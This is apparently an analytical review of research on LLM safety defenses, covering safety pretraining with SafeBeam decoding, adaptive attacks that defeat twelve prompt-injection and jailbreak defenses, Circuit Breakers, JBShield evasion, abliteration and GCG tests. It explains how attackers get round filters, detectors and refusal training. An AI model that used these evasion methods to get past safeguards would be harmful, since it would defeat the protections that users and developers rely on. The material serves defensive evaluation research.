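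SafeBeam is a variation on beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. At each step, beam search extends every partial answer with a few likely next tokens, then keeps the most probable results. Before that selection, SafeBeam computes the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next after each extended answer, and discards the half where the tag is most likely.

In the invented example below, someone asks for an insulting message about a coworker. The program keeps two partial answers, "Sure," (probability 0.60) and "I" (probability 0.30), and extends each with three possible tokens.

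| Extended answer | Probability of the answer so far | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here" | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.30 | Discarded as risky |
| "Sure, I" | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.12 | Discarded as risky |
| "Sure, but" | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.04 | Passes the check, but too improbable |
| "I can't" | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.01 | Kept |
| "I can" | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.10 | Discarded as risky |
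| "I won't" | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 | 0.02 | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would have kept both "Sure, here" and "I can't" and ranked the compliant answer well above the refusal. SafeBeam continues with two refusals.

The check only compares candidates with one another, so SafeBeam would keep three of the six and discard the other three even if all six were dangerous or all six were harmless. The check also takes more computation, because the model has to process every candidate to find the probability of the tag. In the example, that means six candidates per step instead of two.

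### Results at three stages

Maini and colleagues measured ASR after pretraining, after post-training and after further training on mathematics. A base model continues text instead of answering requests, so they tested the pretrained model with harmful requests rewritten as openings for it to complete. For the later stages, they used requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge. They scored the answers using the HarmBench judge with slightly modified instructions.

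The post-training data contained ordinary conversations and two collections of safety examples. Maini and colleagues trained the standard model on the same data, so it is a proper control. Models trained with harmfulness tags also received a small amount of tagged text at this stage.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
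| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues usually compare the outer columns. They give the base models' rates as 44% and 11%, and their headline result is the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% after mathematics training (their chart shows 8.3%). Both comparisons combine the effects of new training data and a different decoding method.

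After mathematics training, the new data alone lowered ASR by 15.8 points, from 38.8% to 23.0%. SafeBeam lowered it by another 14.7 points, almost half of the total reduction. For the base models, SafeBeam's share was slightly more than half. Its contribution is partly a result of the training data, because the model has to learn what the tag means during pretraining, but the model's operator also has to run SafeBeam.

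Anyone who downloads the weights can bypass SafeBeam by decoding in the ordinary way. For an open-weight model, the relevant reduction is therefore from 38.8% to 23.0%, a factor of 1.7 rather than the advertised 4.6.

Safety pretraining did not noticeably reduce general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on raw data and 42.9% for the one trained on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. But both models were weak, scoring 27.4% and 28.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Results from models of this size may not hold for models that can answer dangerous questions competently.

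Maini and colleagues also tested whether safety pretraining made the model refuse too often, using 300 harmless requests that look harmful. The safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful on these as the standard one, although in the paper's introduction they mention a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

### What each kind of data contributed

To find out which changes to the data mattered, Maini and colleagues added them one at a time and measured ASR after mathematics training.

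| Pretraining data | ASR | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Only texts with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten texts | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% in the chart, 20.0% in the text | −2.1 or −5.1 points |

Training only on the safest texts made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result fits Korbak's worry about filtering, but it concerns general harmful requests, many of which need no special knowledge, so it doesn't show that removing text on a narrow technical subject would fail.

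The paper gives two figures for the last step, 23.0% and 20.0%. The 23.0% in the chart is probably right, because it matches the rate for safety pretraining without SafeBeam in the results by stage. If 20.0% were correct, SafeBeam would account for 38% of the headline gain instead of 48%.

Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but on either figure it made the smallest difference of the three additions. A fall of 2.1 points could also be due to chance. Even if they used all of the roughly 1,070 prompts in the four sets, the margin of error on the difference between two such rates would be about 3.6 points, assuming the two results are independent. They report no repeated pretraining runs, which would show how much the rate varies between models trained on the same data.

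They also tried to show that the tag has to be present from the start. A model with standard pretraining that was given the tag only in post-training had an ASR of about 30% after mathematics training, compared with about 8% for a model pretrained with the tag. But the model pretrained with the tag had apparently also been trained on the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tag's timing.

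### Benign fine-tuning as a test

Maini and colleagues deserve credit for not relying on the near-zero rates after post-training, which would have let them claim at most an improvement from 1.6% to 0.0%. They call these rates misleading and warn that safety tuning alone "provides a false sense of safety". Instead, they looked for a test that would show a difference between the models, and chose one in which the standard model had already received ordinary safety training.

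That test was benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Companies often fine-tune models on their own harmless data, which can unintentionally weaken the models' safety behavior. The standard model's score rose from 1.6% to 38.8%. The safety-pretrained model was safer than the standard model after the same fine-tuning, with or without SafeBeam. In this case, the usual fixed test had understated the difference between the models because both had scored close to the minimum on it.

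Maini and colleagues argue that post-training can remove superficial risks from a model, but that risks absorbed early in pretraining are much harder to remove. Consistent with this theory, mathematics training undid most of the effect of post-training, which suggests that the risks from pretraining had stayed in the model. ASR returned to 88% of the base model's rate with standard pretraining, 80% with safety pretraining, and 72% with both safety pretraining and SafeBeam. These percentages are rough because the base models faced differently worded prompts.

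The same figures weaken the claim that the safety-pretrained model retained its post-training much better. Maini and colleagues call its increase in ASR marginal, but without SafeBeam the rate rose by 22 points. The model ended up safer mainly because it was safer before post-training. Safety pretraining also relies on safe behavior being hard to remove if the model learns it early. Brief training on school mathematics doesn't test this, because it isn't an attempt to remove that behavior.

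An attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on mathematics, so the 38.8% and 23.0% are lower bounds on what such an attacker could achieve against the two models. One who chose the training data to restore harmful behavior would probably do better. Some harmless examples also do more damage than others, and Maini and colleagues cite work on how to identify them. They report results for only one harmless dataset, so fine-tuning on a different one could accidentally produce a higher ASR.

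The judge is another source of uncertainty. Under its instructions, an answer that merely discusses a harmful act does not count as harmful, and a model trained on the rewritten texts learns to discuss harmful subjects in an educational tone. Developers often want this, but an educational answer could still contain usable information, which the rewriting was meant to preserve, and the judge might count that answer as safe. Maini and colleagues report no human check of the judge's verdicts.

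### Refusal data and the JailbreakBench categories

The refusal dialogues cover largely the same types of harm as JailbreakBench, one of the four test sets. Maini and colleagues instructed a model to write the dialogues using requests from eight categories of harm, all of which appear under the same names in JailbreakBench.

| JailbreakBench category | Named in the instructions for the refusal data? |
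|---|---|
| Harassment/Discrimination | Yes |
| Malware/Hacking | Yes |
| Physical harm | Yes |
| Economic harm | Yes |
| Fraud/Deception | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes |
| Sexual/Adult content | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes |
| Expert advice | No |
| Government decision-making | No |

The moral education texts are based on the same dialogues, so they cover the same categories. The match is unsurprising, because Alexander Robey worked on both projects and any sensible list of harms would include most of these subjects.

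It also doesn't mean that test prompts leaked into the training data, since the dialogues started from harmful web pages, not from the benchmark. But Maini and colleagues don't report searching their corpus for the test requests or close paraphrases, and all four test sets were public before they published the paper.

Even without a leak, the overlap makes the test easier because the model was trained to refuse the kinds of requests in the benchmark. Its ASR may be higher on harms missing from the refusal data. HarmBench has one such group, its 100 requests for copyrighted text. JailbreakBench has two, expert advice and government decision-making. Comparing them with the other eight categories would test whether the refusals generalize, but Maini and colleagues give only the overall rate. The two categories also contain just 20 requests, so a rate of 20% on them would have a margin of error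 of about 18 points, and a convincing comparison would need many more requests.

### Attacks missing from the tests

Maini and colleagues argue that post-training gives only superficial safety, and they cite two optimized attacks, GCG and PAIR, as evidence. Three of them had helped develop GCG or PAIR. But they report no results from either attack on their own models, or from any other search for prompts that would break those models. In the abstract of the 2025 NeurIPS version, they repeat the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% and mention no additional attacks.

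Without such tests, the published figures can't show whether safety pretraining makes a model harder to jailbreak. Both post-trained models complied with almost none of the plain requests. Optimized prompts might get both models to comply with nearly all requests, in which case safety pretraining would add no protection against those prompts. They might also work much less often on the safety-pretrained model, because it was trained on refusals and explanations of harm throughout pretraining.

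SafeBeam needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. It uses an extra signal to reject dangerous output, like the detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017. Their successful attacks fooled the classifier and the detector together. An equivalent attack on SafeBeam would search for prompts that draw a harmful answer while keeping the tag's probability low. A standard GCG run optimizes only for an agreeable opening, so if it failed against SafeBeam, that would not show that a better-designed attack would fail too.

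Maini and colleagues also report no test in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. Their refusal dialogues mostly teach the model to decline at the start, so this attack could skip the part of the answer that the training changed most. But the tags and rewritten texts apply to whole passages, and might help the model change course later in an answer.

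Maini and colleagues published their refusal dialogues, moral education texts and base-model prompts, so other researchers could run some of the missing tests. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) applied abliteration to the released models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested related methods with GCG.

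## Twelve language-model defenses under adaptive attack, 2025

Maini and colleagues reported no adaptive attacks on their safety-pretrained models, but in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve other language-model defenses. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

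None of the twelve defenses changes a model's pretraining data. Two protect against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads for a user.

### The defenses and the attackers

Some defenses add instructions to the prompt, and some train the model further. Others put a separate classifier before or after the model, or run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The table gives the highest ASR that an automated attack reached on any model.

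| Approach | Defense | How it works | Attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 100% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a safety prompt optimized against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's processing of harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
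| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for a larger model that uses tools | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 94% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | Search | 99% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Same | Search | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | Search | 71% |
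| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret check | MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | Search | 95% |

All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some prompts, score the results, keep the most promising prompts and use them to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

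- The gradient attack was GCG, which they ran only against RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a prompt, sees the answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions per request, or 160 attempts, and the scores update its weights. It also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.
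- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising prompts, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The limit is 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They did not know whether a challenge included a defense.

None of these attackers could change the defended model's weights. The search needed only the system's outputs and, against filters, the filter's confidence score. Against Circuit Breakers and RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack also used the probabilities the model assigned to harmful text. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because their attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving anything harmful.

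### The gain over undefended models

Nasr and colleagues also attacked undefended models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks with a fixed set of injected instructions, so the fixed and adaptive gains defined earlier can be calculated for several of the defenses. Each arrow in the table runs from the undefended model's result to the defended model's. The undefended model is Llama 3.3 70B for MetaSecAlign and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the others.

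| Defense | Fixed ASR | Fixed gain | ASR under search | Adaptive gain | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 35% → 5% | 30 points | 100% → 96% | 4 points | 57% → 73% |
| MELON | 30% → 0% | 30 points | 100% → 89% | 11 points | 74% → 58% |
| PIGuard | 30% → 0% | 30 points | 100% → 71% | 29 points | 74% → 39% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 30% → 21% | 9 points | 100% → 95% | 5 points | 74% → 73% |
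| Spotlighting | 30% → 28% | 2 points | 100% → 99% | 1 point | 74% → 75% |
| Model Armor | 30% → 28% | 2 points | 100% → 90% | 10 points | 74% → 59% |

MetaSecAlign, MELON and PIGuard each show a gain of 30 points on the fixed test, but their gains under adaptive attack are 4, 11 and 29 points, respectively. The fixed test greatly overstated the benefit of MetaSecAlign and MELON but was about right for PIGuard. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, because the search ran only once on each of just 80 scenarios.

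Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it, so some of the filter's success against attacks may come from blocking too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that filters like this would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

The most striking increases in attack success rate were for MetaSecAlign, from the 2% its developers reported to 96%, and for Spotlighting, from 1% to 99%. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which already has its own defense. Without Spotlighting, that model's rate was 5% under the fixed attack and 96% under search. Spotlighting therefore lowered the rate by 4 percentage points on the fixed test and did not lower it under search.

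On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defense, so it measured no gain from any defense. The search succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The fixed test apparently understated the benefit of both defenses here. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not try one.

### People and automated search

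At least one contest participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. A developer who ran only the search would have missed a weakness in nearly a third of these scenarios.

The comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each scenario, while the search was run only once and its results vary widely between runs. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

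Automated attacks work less well on text than on images, partly because text has no intermediate values. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack on an image classifier also has a precise goal, which is to produce a wrong label. No formula defines a harmful answer, so an automated attack on a language model has to pursue a substitute, such as a reply that opens agreeably. Many of the best jailbreaks also rely on role-play or on persuasion over several messages, which are hard to find by changing one token at a time.

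The lack of a definition also affects scoring. If a model repeats a harmful passage at an attacker's request, the answer contains harmful text, but the attacker has learned nothing. A defense can also score well just because it resembles the judge. In the extreme case Rando and colleagues describe, a developer uses the judge itself as a filter, so the defense necessarily gets a perfect score. Developers of data-centric methods could face a milder version of this problem if they use similar models to select the training text and to judge the answers.

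### Limited budgets and casual misuse

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, which few real attackers have. This assumption matters less for the search attack, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. The assumption is a more serious limitation for the Circuit Breakers result, because they tested that defense only with reinforcement learning, which requires someone to train a capable model that has no safety training of its own.

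Attack budgets make a bigger difference with current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. Attacks against it succeeded 13% of the time within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget. Neither figure alone describes the model's robustness, so developers should report how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

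A defense can also be useful without stopping a determined attacker. In one contest scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Most people who gave up after a few tries would have failed, even though participants eventually beat every challenge. Spotlighting did not have this effect in its scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% with it, though the increase may only reflect differences in who took part or how much practice they had.

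Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defense because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. A fixed prompt set can support a claim about casual misuse if its prompts resemble what casual users currently try, but not a claim that the model withstands people who study the defense.

### Circuit Breakers

Of the twelve defenses, Circuit Breakers is the most relevant to safety pretraining, because it also uses examples of harmful text to change how a model behaves under any attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) applies it after ordinary safety training. Its main technique is representation rerouting, which Che and colleagues later undid by fine-tuning.

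The developer collects one set of harmful answers and another of ordinary conversations and refusals. If the model already refuses harmful requests, the developer removes the requests from the first set and keeps only the answers, so that training acts on what the model does after a refusal has failed.

Write *r*₀(*x*) for the original model's internal activity while it processes text *x*, and *r*(*x*) for the activity of the model in training. For a harmful answer *x*ₕ and a harmless text *x*ₒ, training minimizes

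$$L=c_h\,\max\big(0,\cos(r_0(x_h),r(x_h))\big)+c_o\,\big\|r_0(x_o)-r(x_o)\big\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term therefore pushes the model to process harmful answers differently than it originally did, while the second keeps its processing of harmless text the same. The weight *c*ₕ is larger at first, and the two weights are equal by the end. If the training works, a model that starts a harmful answer soon produces nonsense or stops.

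Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" because it targets the harmful answer, which should look much the same inside the model whatever prompt produced it. Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were impressive:

| Test on HarmBench | Ordinary safety training | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request with a language model | 18.7% | 7.5% |
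| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker sets the input's internal values directly | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The following month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test in which the attacker directly sets the numbers that represent the input tokens. Changing the optimizer and the starting text raised the ASR on the Llama model from 9.6% to 51.7%. It reached 100% when the attack also generated 20 answers per request and counted as successful if any of them was harmful. The same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without Circuit Breakers.

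Only someone with the model's weights can run this attack, so it is unrealistic against a closed commercial model. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check, much like the unlimited attack on image classifiers.

The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues used only text and also reached 100% ASR against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. They report no matching figure for an undefended model, but no model can have a higher ASR, so Circuit Breakers had no adaptive gain at that budget. Che and colleagues had found that representation rerouting withstood five existing prompt attacks on biology questions. A prompt attack fitted to the defense might have done better there too, although recalling technical facts is a different task from complying with general harmful requests.

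### Why training on known attacks did not generalize

StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to resist attack examples generated in advance. The successful attacks on StruQ often imitated messages from the system's operator, which the training had apparently not covered well enough. Nasr and colleagues argue that small collections of known attacks encourage overfitting, and that a real attacker will always look for an attack outside the collection.

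"The Attacker Moves Second" compares training on a fixed set of attacks with adversarial training on images, which worked only when developers kept searching for new attacks on the current network. Even continued searching protects mainly against the kinds of attack the search can find, as R2D2's weakness to PAIR showed.

A later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, similarly attributes the failures of adversarial training to generated examples that cover too few attack strategies. In its tests, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

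Nasr and colleagues put Circuit Breakers in the same group, but this explanation fits it less well because its developers trained on harmful answers rather than attacks. Those answers were also a fixed collection, though. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, each model's robustness depended largely on how close the test category was to its training data. The reinforcement-learning attack may therefore have succeeded by drawing out harmful answers that differed enough from the training examples, but nobody has confirmed this.

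### JBShield

Developers can test a defense with their own adaptive attack and still badly misjudge its robustness. JBShield flags a prompt only if two signals in the model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against a version of GCG that they had modified to evade it.

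Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, noticed that an attacker has to suppress only one of the two signals. They tried several search goals on 100 HarmBench requests, with full access to the model and the defense:

| Goal of the search | ASR |
|---|---|
| Weaken the model's refusal | 1% to 6% |
| Evade the detector | 0% to 50%, depending on the signal targeted |
| Weaken the refusal and suppress the harmful-content signal | 41% to 53% |

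The combined attack's success rate averaged 46.2% over five settings, one of which used JBShield's own test prompts. When JBShield also steered the model back toward a refusal, the highest rate was 30.7%. Derya and Sunar counted only requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt, which slightly favors the combined attack. In its best setting, the combined attack succeeded on 47 of all 100 requests, the same number as the best attack that targeted only the detector.

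They then proposed a replacement that compares 15 measurements from three layers of the model with those from normal prompts. Their strongest adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps. That is a better result than JBShield's under a better-documented test, but like JBShield's 0%, it comes from the defense's own developers. The replacement also missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, and they tested it on only one model.

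### Whether the result transfers to pretraining

Nasr and colleagues showed that low ASRs on fixed sets are weak evidence of robustness, but their study can't show that pretraining methods fail, because it tested none. The twelve defenses also weren't a random sample. They left out defenses that make a model plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injected instructions can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios.

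There are good reasons to expect safety pretraining to fail in the same way. Its refusals and moral lessons are also a fixed set, and the model may still know enough to give a harmful answer if an attacker finds the right prompt. Circuit Breakers was also supposed to work against every attack, because it changed the model's behavior at a deeper level than refusal training does.

Safety pretraining, however, uses far more text than these training defenses and shapes the model from the beginning, which could narrow the gap in coverage that Wei and colleagues blamed for some jailbreaks. The models that Korbak and colleagues trained on labeled text kept most of their advantage under attack. This is encouraging, but the attack was weak.

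The argument for knowledge filtering is stronger because a prompt can bypass a model's refusals but can't elicit a fact that the model never learned and can't infer. O'Brien and colleagues built their method on this idea, and Rando and colleagues describe it as the motivation for much of the research on models that resist fine-tuning. Filtering also gives testers a more precise question, because they can check whether a model can supply certain facts without deciding whether an answer is harmful.

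*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is partly similar to a model that never learned the secret, because in both cases persuading the model doesn't help the attacker. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that developers have mostly tested defenses outside the model on fixed benchmarks too.

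The argument for filtering applies only to harms that depend on rare knowledge. A model can write a threatening message without such knowledge, so filtering biology papers won't prevent it. Filters also miss some documents, and attackers can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. They can also put the missing information in the prompt, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tried combining filtered data with Circuit Breakers.

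## Attacks on safety-pretrained models, 2025 to 2026

Direct evidence on safety pretraining comes from a few small tests. Two research groups attacked models released by Maini and colleagues, and a third attacked new models built with the same recipe. Models trained with the full recipe held up well against a standard edit to their internal activity, but under GCG with ordinary decoding they did not do noticeably better than a model trained only on safe text. None of the groups designed an attack specifically for safety pretraining, so the results give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

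### A filtered model under five attacks

O'Brien and colleagues mainly studied knowledge filtering, but in an appendix they attacked two of the 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Maini and colleagues. One was a baseline, and they describe the other as trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, but they don't name the exact version.

O'Brien and colleagues probably tested the model trained only on texts with a safety score of 0. "Filtered" would be an odd word for the full recipe, which also rewrites harmful text and adds refusals. The Carnegie Mellon group behind safety pretraining mentions both steps in its model card for the full-recipe version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*. O'Brien and colleagues also present their test as a follow-up to the earlier finding that filtering alone raised the attack success rate. If this reading is right, their results apply only to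 the filtering part of safety pretraining, not to the rewritten texts, refusals or moral lessons.

The attacks were built from harmful requests and answers in an existing dataset, with 250 examples held out for testing. GPT-4o judged the models' answers using a modified StrongREJECT rubric that also covered correctness.

| Attack | How it works | Filtered model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
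| Few-shot prompt | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers | Much more vulnerable on average |
| Universal GCG | Searches for one string that works on many requests, in 5 iterations | Both fairly resistant |
| Latent-space attack | Optimizes a change to the model's internal activity, in 128 steps | Both fairly resistant |
| Fine-tuning, in two versions | Trains all the weights, or a small set of added ones, on 3,900 compliant answers for 1,218 steps | Slightly more resistant on average |

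O'Brien and colleagues give these results only in a chart, and their averages include versions of each model with extra defenses, but the direction of the differences is still informative. Attackers who could only write prompts had more success against the filtered model, so filtering appears to have made this kind of attack easier. The fixed tests of Maini and colleagues had results in the same direction, so in this case they correctly indicated this weakness.

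The resistance to GCG is much weaker evidence. The attack ran for only five iterations with 256 candidates each, so it tried 1,280 candidate strings, 0.5% of the number in a usual run, and could change at most five tokens. It also had to find a single string that worked for many requests, which is harder than finding one for each. O'Brien and colleagues tried to tune the attack, but a search this short can't show whether a model is robust or would fail after a few hundred more steps.

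They also added Circuit Breakers to both models and found it effective. Its training examples came from the same dataset as the attacks and test requests, which probably helped. Schwinn and Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers on a larger model with a better-tuned attack. Another defense, training the models on incompetent answers to harmful requests, was largely ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked so much better for dangerous biology because it requires precise facts. A model can learn such facts only from a small share of its training documents, which a developer can remove. Willingness to comply, or a toxic style, requires no particular facts and can emerge from ordinary text. This explanation is plausible, but their two cases also differ in model size, filter and test.

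### Toxic text and steering

If filtering out harmful text makes a model easier to attack, adding it might make the model harder to attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data.

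They reasoned that a model that rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity only vaguely, mixed up with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities. As some support for this, they found that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity recognized toxic text slightly more accurately when the models' training data included 4chan.

Li and colleagues then steered the models, shifting their internal activity away from toxicity as the models generated text. They also ran GCG on 200 AdvBench requests. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from prompts about demographic groups. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

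| Measure | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no steering | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Toxicity, strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| ASR under GCG, no steering | 80% | 82% |
| ASR under GCG, strong steering | 46% | 38.5% |
| Loss, no steering | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Loss, strong steering | 2.88 | 3.23 |

On the fixed toxicity prompts, steering worked far better on the model trained on 4chan data. Under the GCG attack, that model's advantage was 7.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The two tests measure different harms, so their gains are not directly comparable.

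A lower ASR could also come from weaker language ability. The steered 4chan model was noticeably worse at predicting text. Its loss of 3.23 corresponds to choosing among about 25 equally likely next tokens, compared with 18 for the steered clean model and about 14 for both models without steering. It may sometimes have failed to give a harmful answer because its output was incoherent.

Li and colleagues don't say whether GCG searched against the steered model or reused strings found without steering. If it reused strings, an attacker who searched against the steered model might succeed much more than 38.5% of the time. They also don't report the ASR for the same requests without GCG, so readers can't tell how much the attack added.

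Without steering, the 4chan data barely changed how well GCG worked. This is some evidence that a developer can leave toxic text in the corpus without making GCG more effective, but it doesn't show that the text protects the model.

### Removing the refusal direction

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of the safety-pretraining recipe under the same attack. The attack was a form of abliteration that removes the refusal-related pattern from the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the stored weights. Sachin Goyal, one of the developers of safety pretraining, took part in the study.

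They tested ten models, each with and without the edit, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. In the methods section, they count six safety-pretraining versions and four other open models, but elsewhere they report seven and three. The table shows how the edit affected refusals of harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| Raw data | Fewer refusals |
| Only texts with a safety score of 0 | Fewer refusals |
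| Plus rewritten texts | Most refusals of any version before the edit, but many lost after it |
| Plus rewritten texts and harmfulness tags | Small change, with refusals still high |
| Plus rewritten texts and refusal dialogues | Smaller loss than with rewritten texts alone |
| Plus all three | Smallest change, with most harmful requests still refused |

The version with rewritten texts would have ranked first in a test without the edit, but after the edit it fell behind versions that had initially refused less often. Developers who chose their training data by refusal rates measured before the edit would have picked a version whose safety was easy to remove.

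Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining several kinds of data spreads the signs of harm across many features of the model, so removing one pattern leaves others in place. The results fit this explanation, but an obvious next attack is to look for the other patterns and remove them too. They didn't try this, and they used the same settings on every model. By contrast, Kuo and colleagues had tried 96 abliteration settings for each request.

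One of their own comparisons shows that the edit can fail for reasons unrelated to safety pretraining. It removed none of the refusals of Qwen3, an open model trained without this special data, although earlier researchers had found the previous Qwen generation highly vulnerable. Qwen3 may be unusually robust, or the standard settings may not have suited it. The same two explanations remain possible for the full safety-pretraining recipe until someone searches for better settings.

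The conclusion that "refusal-only" training is fragile has less support, because the study lists no version with refusal dialogues but without rewritten texts. The refusal dialogues reduced the damage when they were combined with rewritten texts.

The judges only decided whether an answer was a refusal, so an answer could count as a success for the attacker while containing nothing harmful. This matters especially for models trained on rewritten texts, which may respond to a dangerous request with historical background. The judges could also count a harmful answer as a refusal. Some answers began with a warning and then gave substantial guidance, and these were among the hardest to classify.

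Agnihotri and colleagues checked the judges on ten of the requests. Two people labeled the answers from all 20 systems and agreed on 195 of 200. The correlation with the human labels was about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, the main judge, and about 0.75 for a search for refusal phrases. These correlations compare the number of refusals per model, so they don't show that the judge and the people agreed on each answer. Smaller models were poor judges. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labeled nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including many that ChatGPT-5 did not.

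With only 50 harmful requests per model, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Large drops after the edit are convincing, but the ranking of the two or three best versions is uncertain.

### GCG and the timing of safety data

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), by Dylan Sam and four other developers of safety pretraining, contains the most thorough GCG test of the recipe, although its main subject is timing. Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They began with safe text only and added the rewritten texts, refusals and other safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. They trained a fourth model, labeled 100%, only on safe text throughout.

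They tested the models on plain requests at the same three stages as Maini and colleagues, then ran GCG on each model for 500 steps, 100 times as many steps as O'Brien and colleagues used. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
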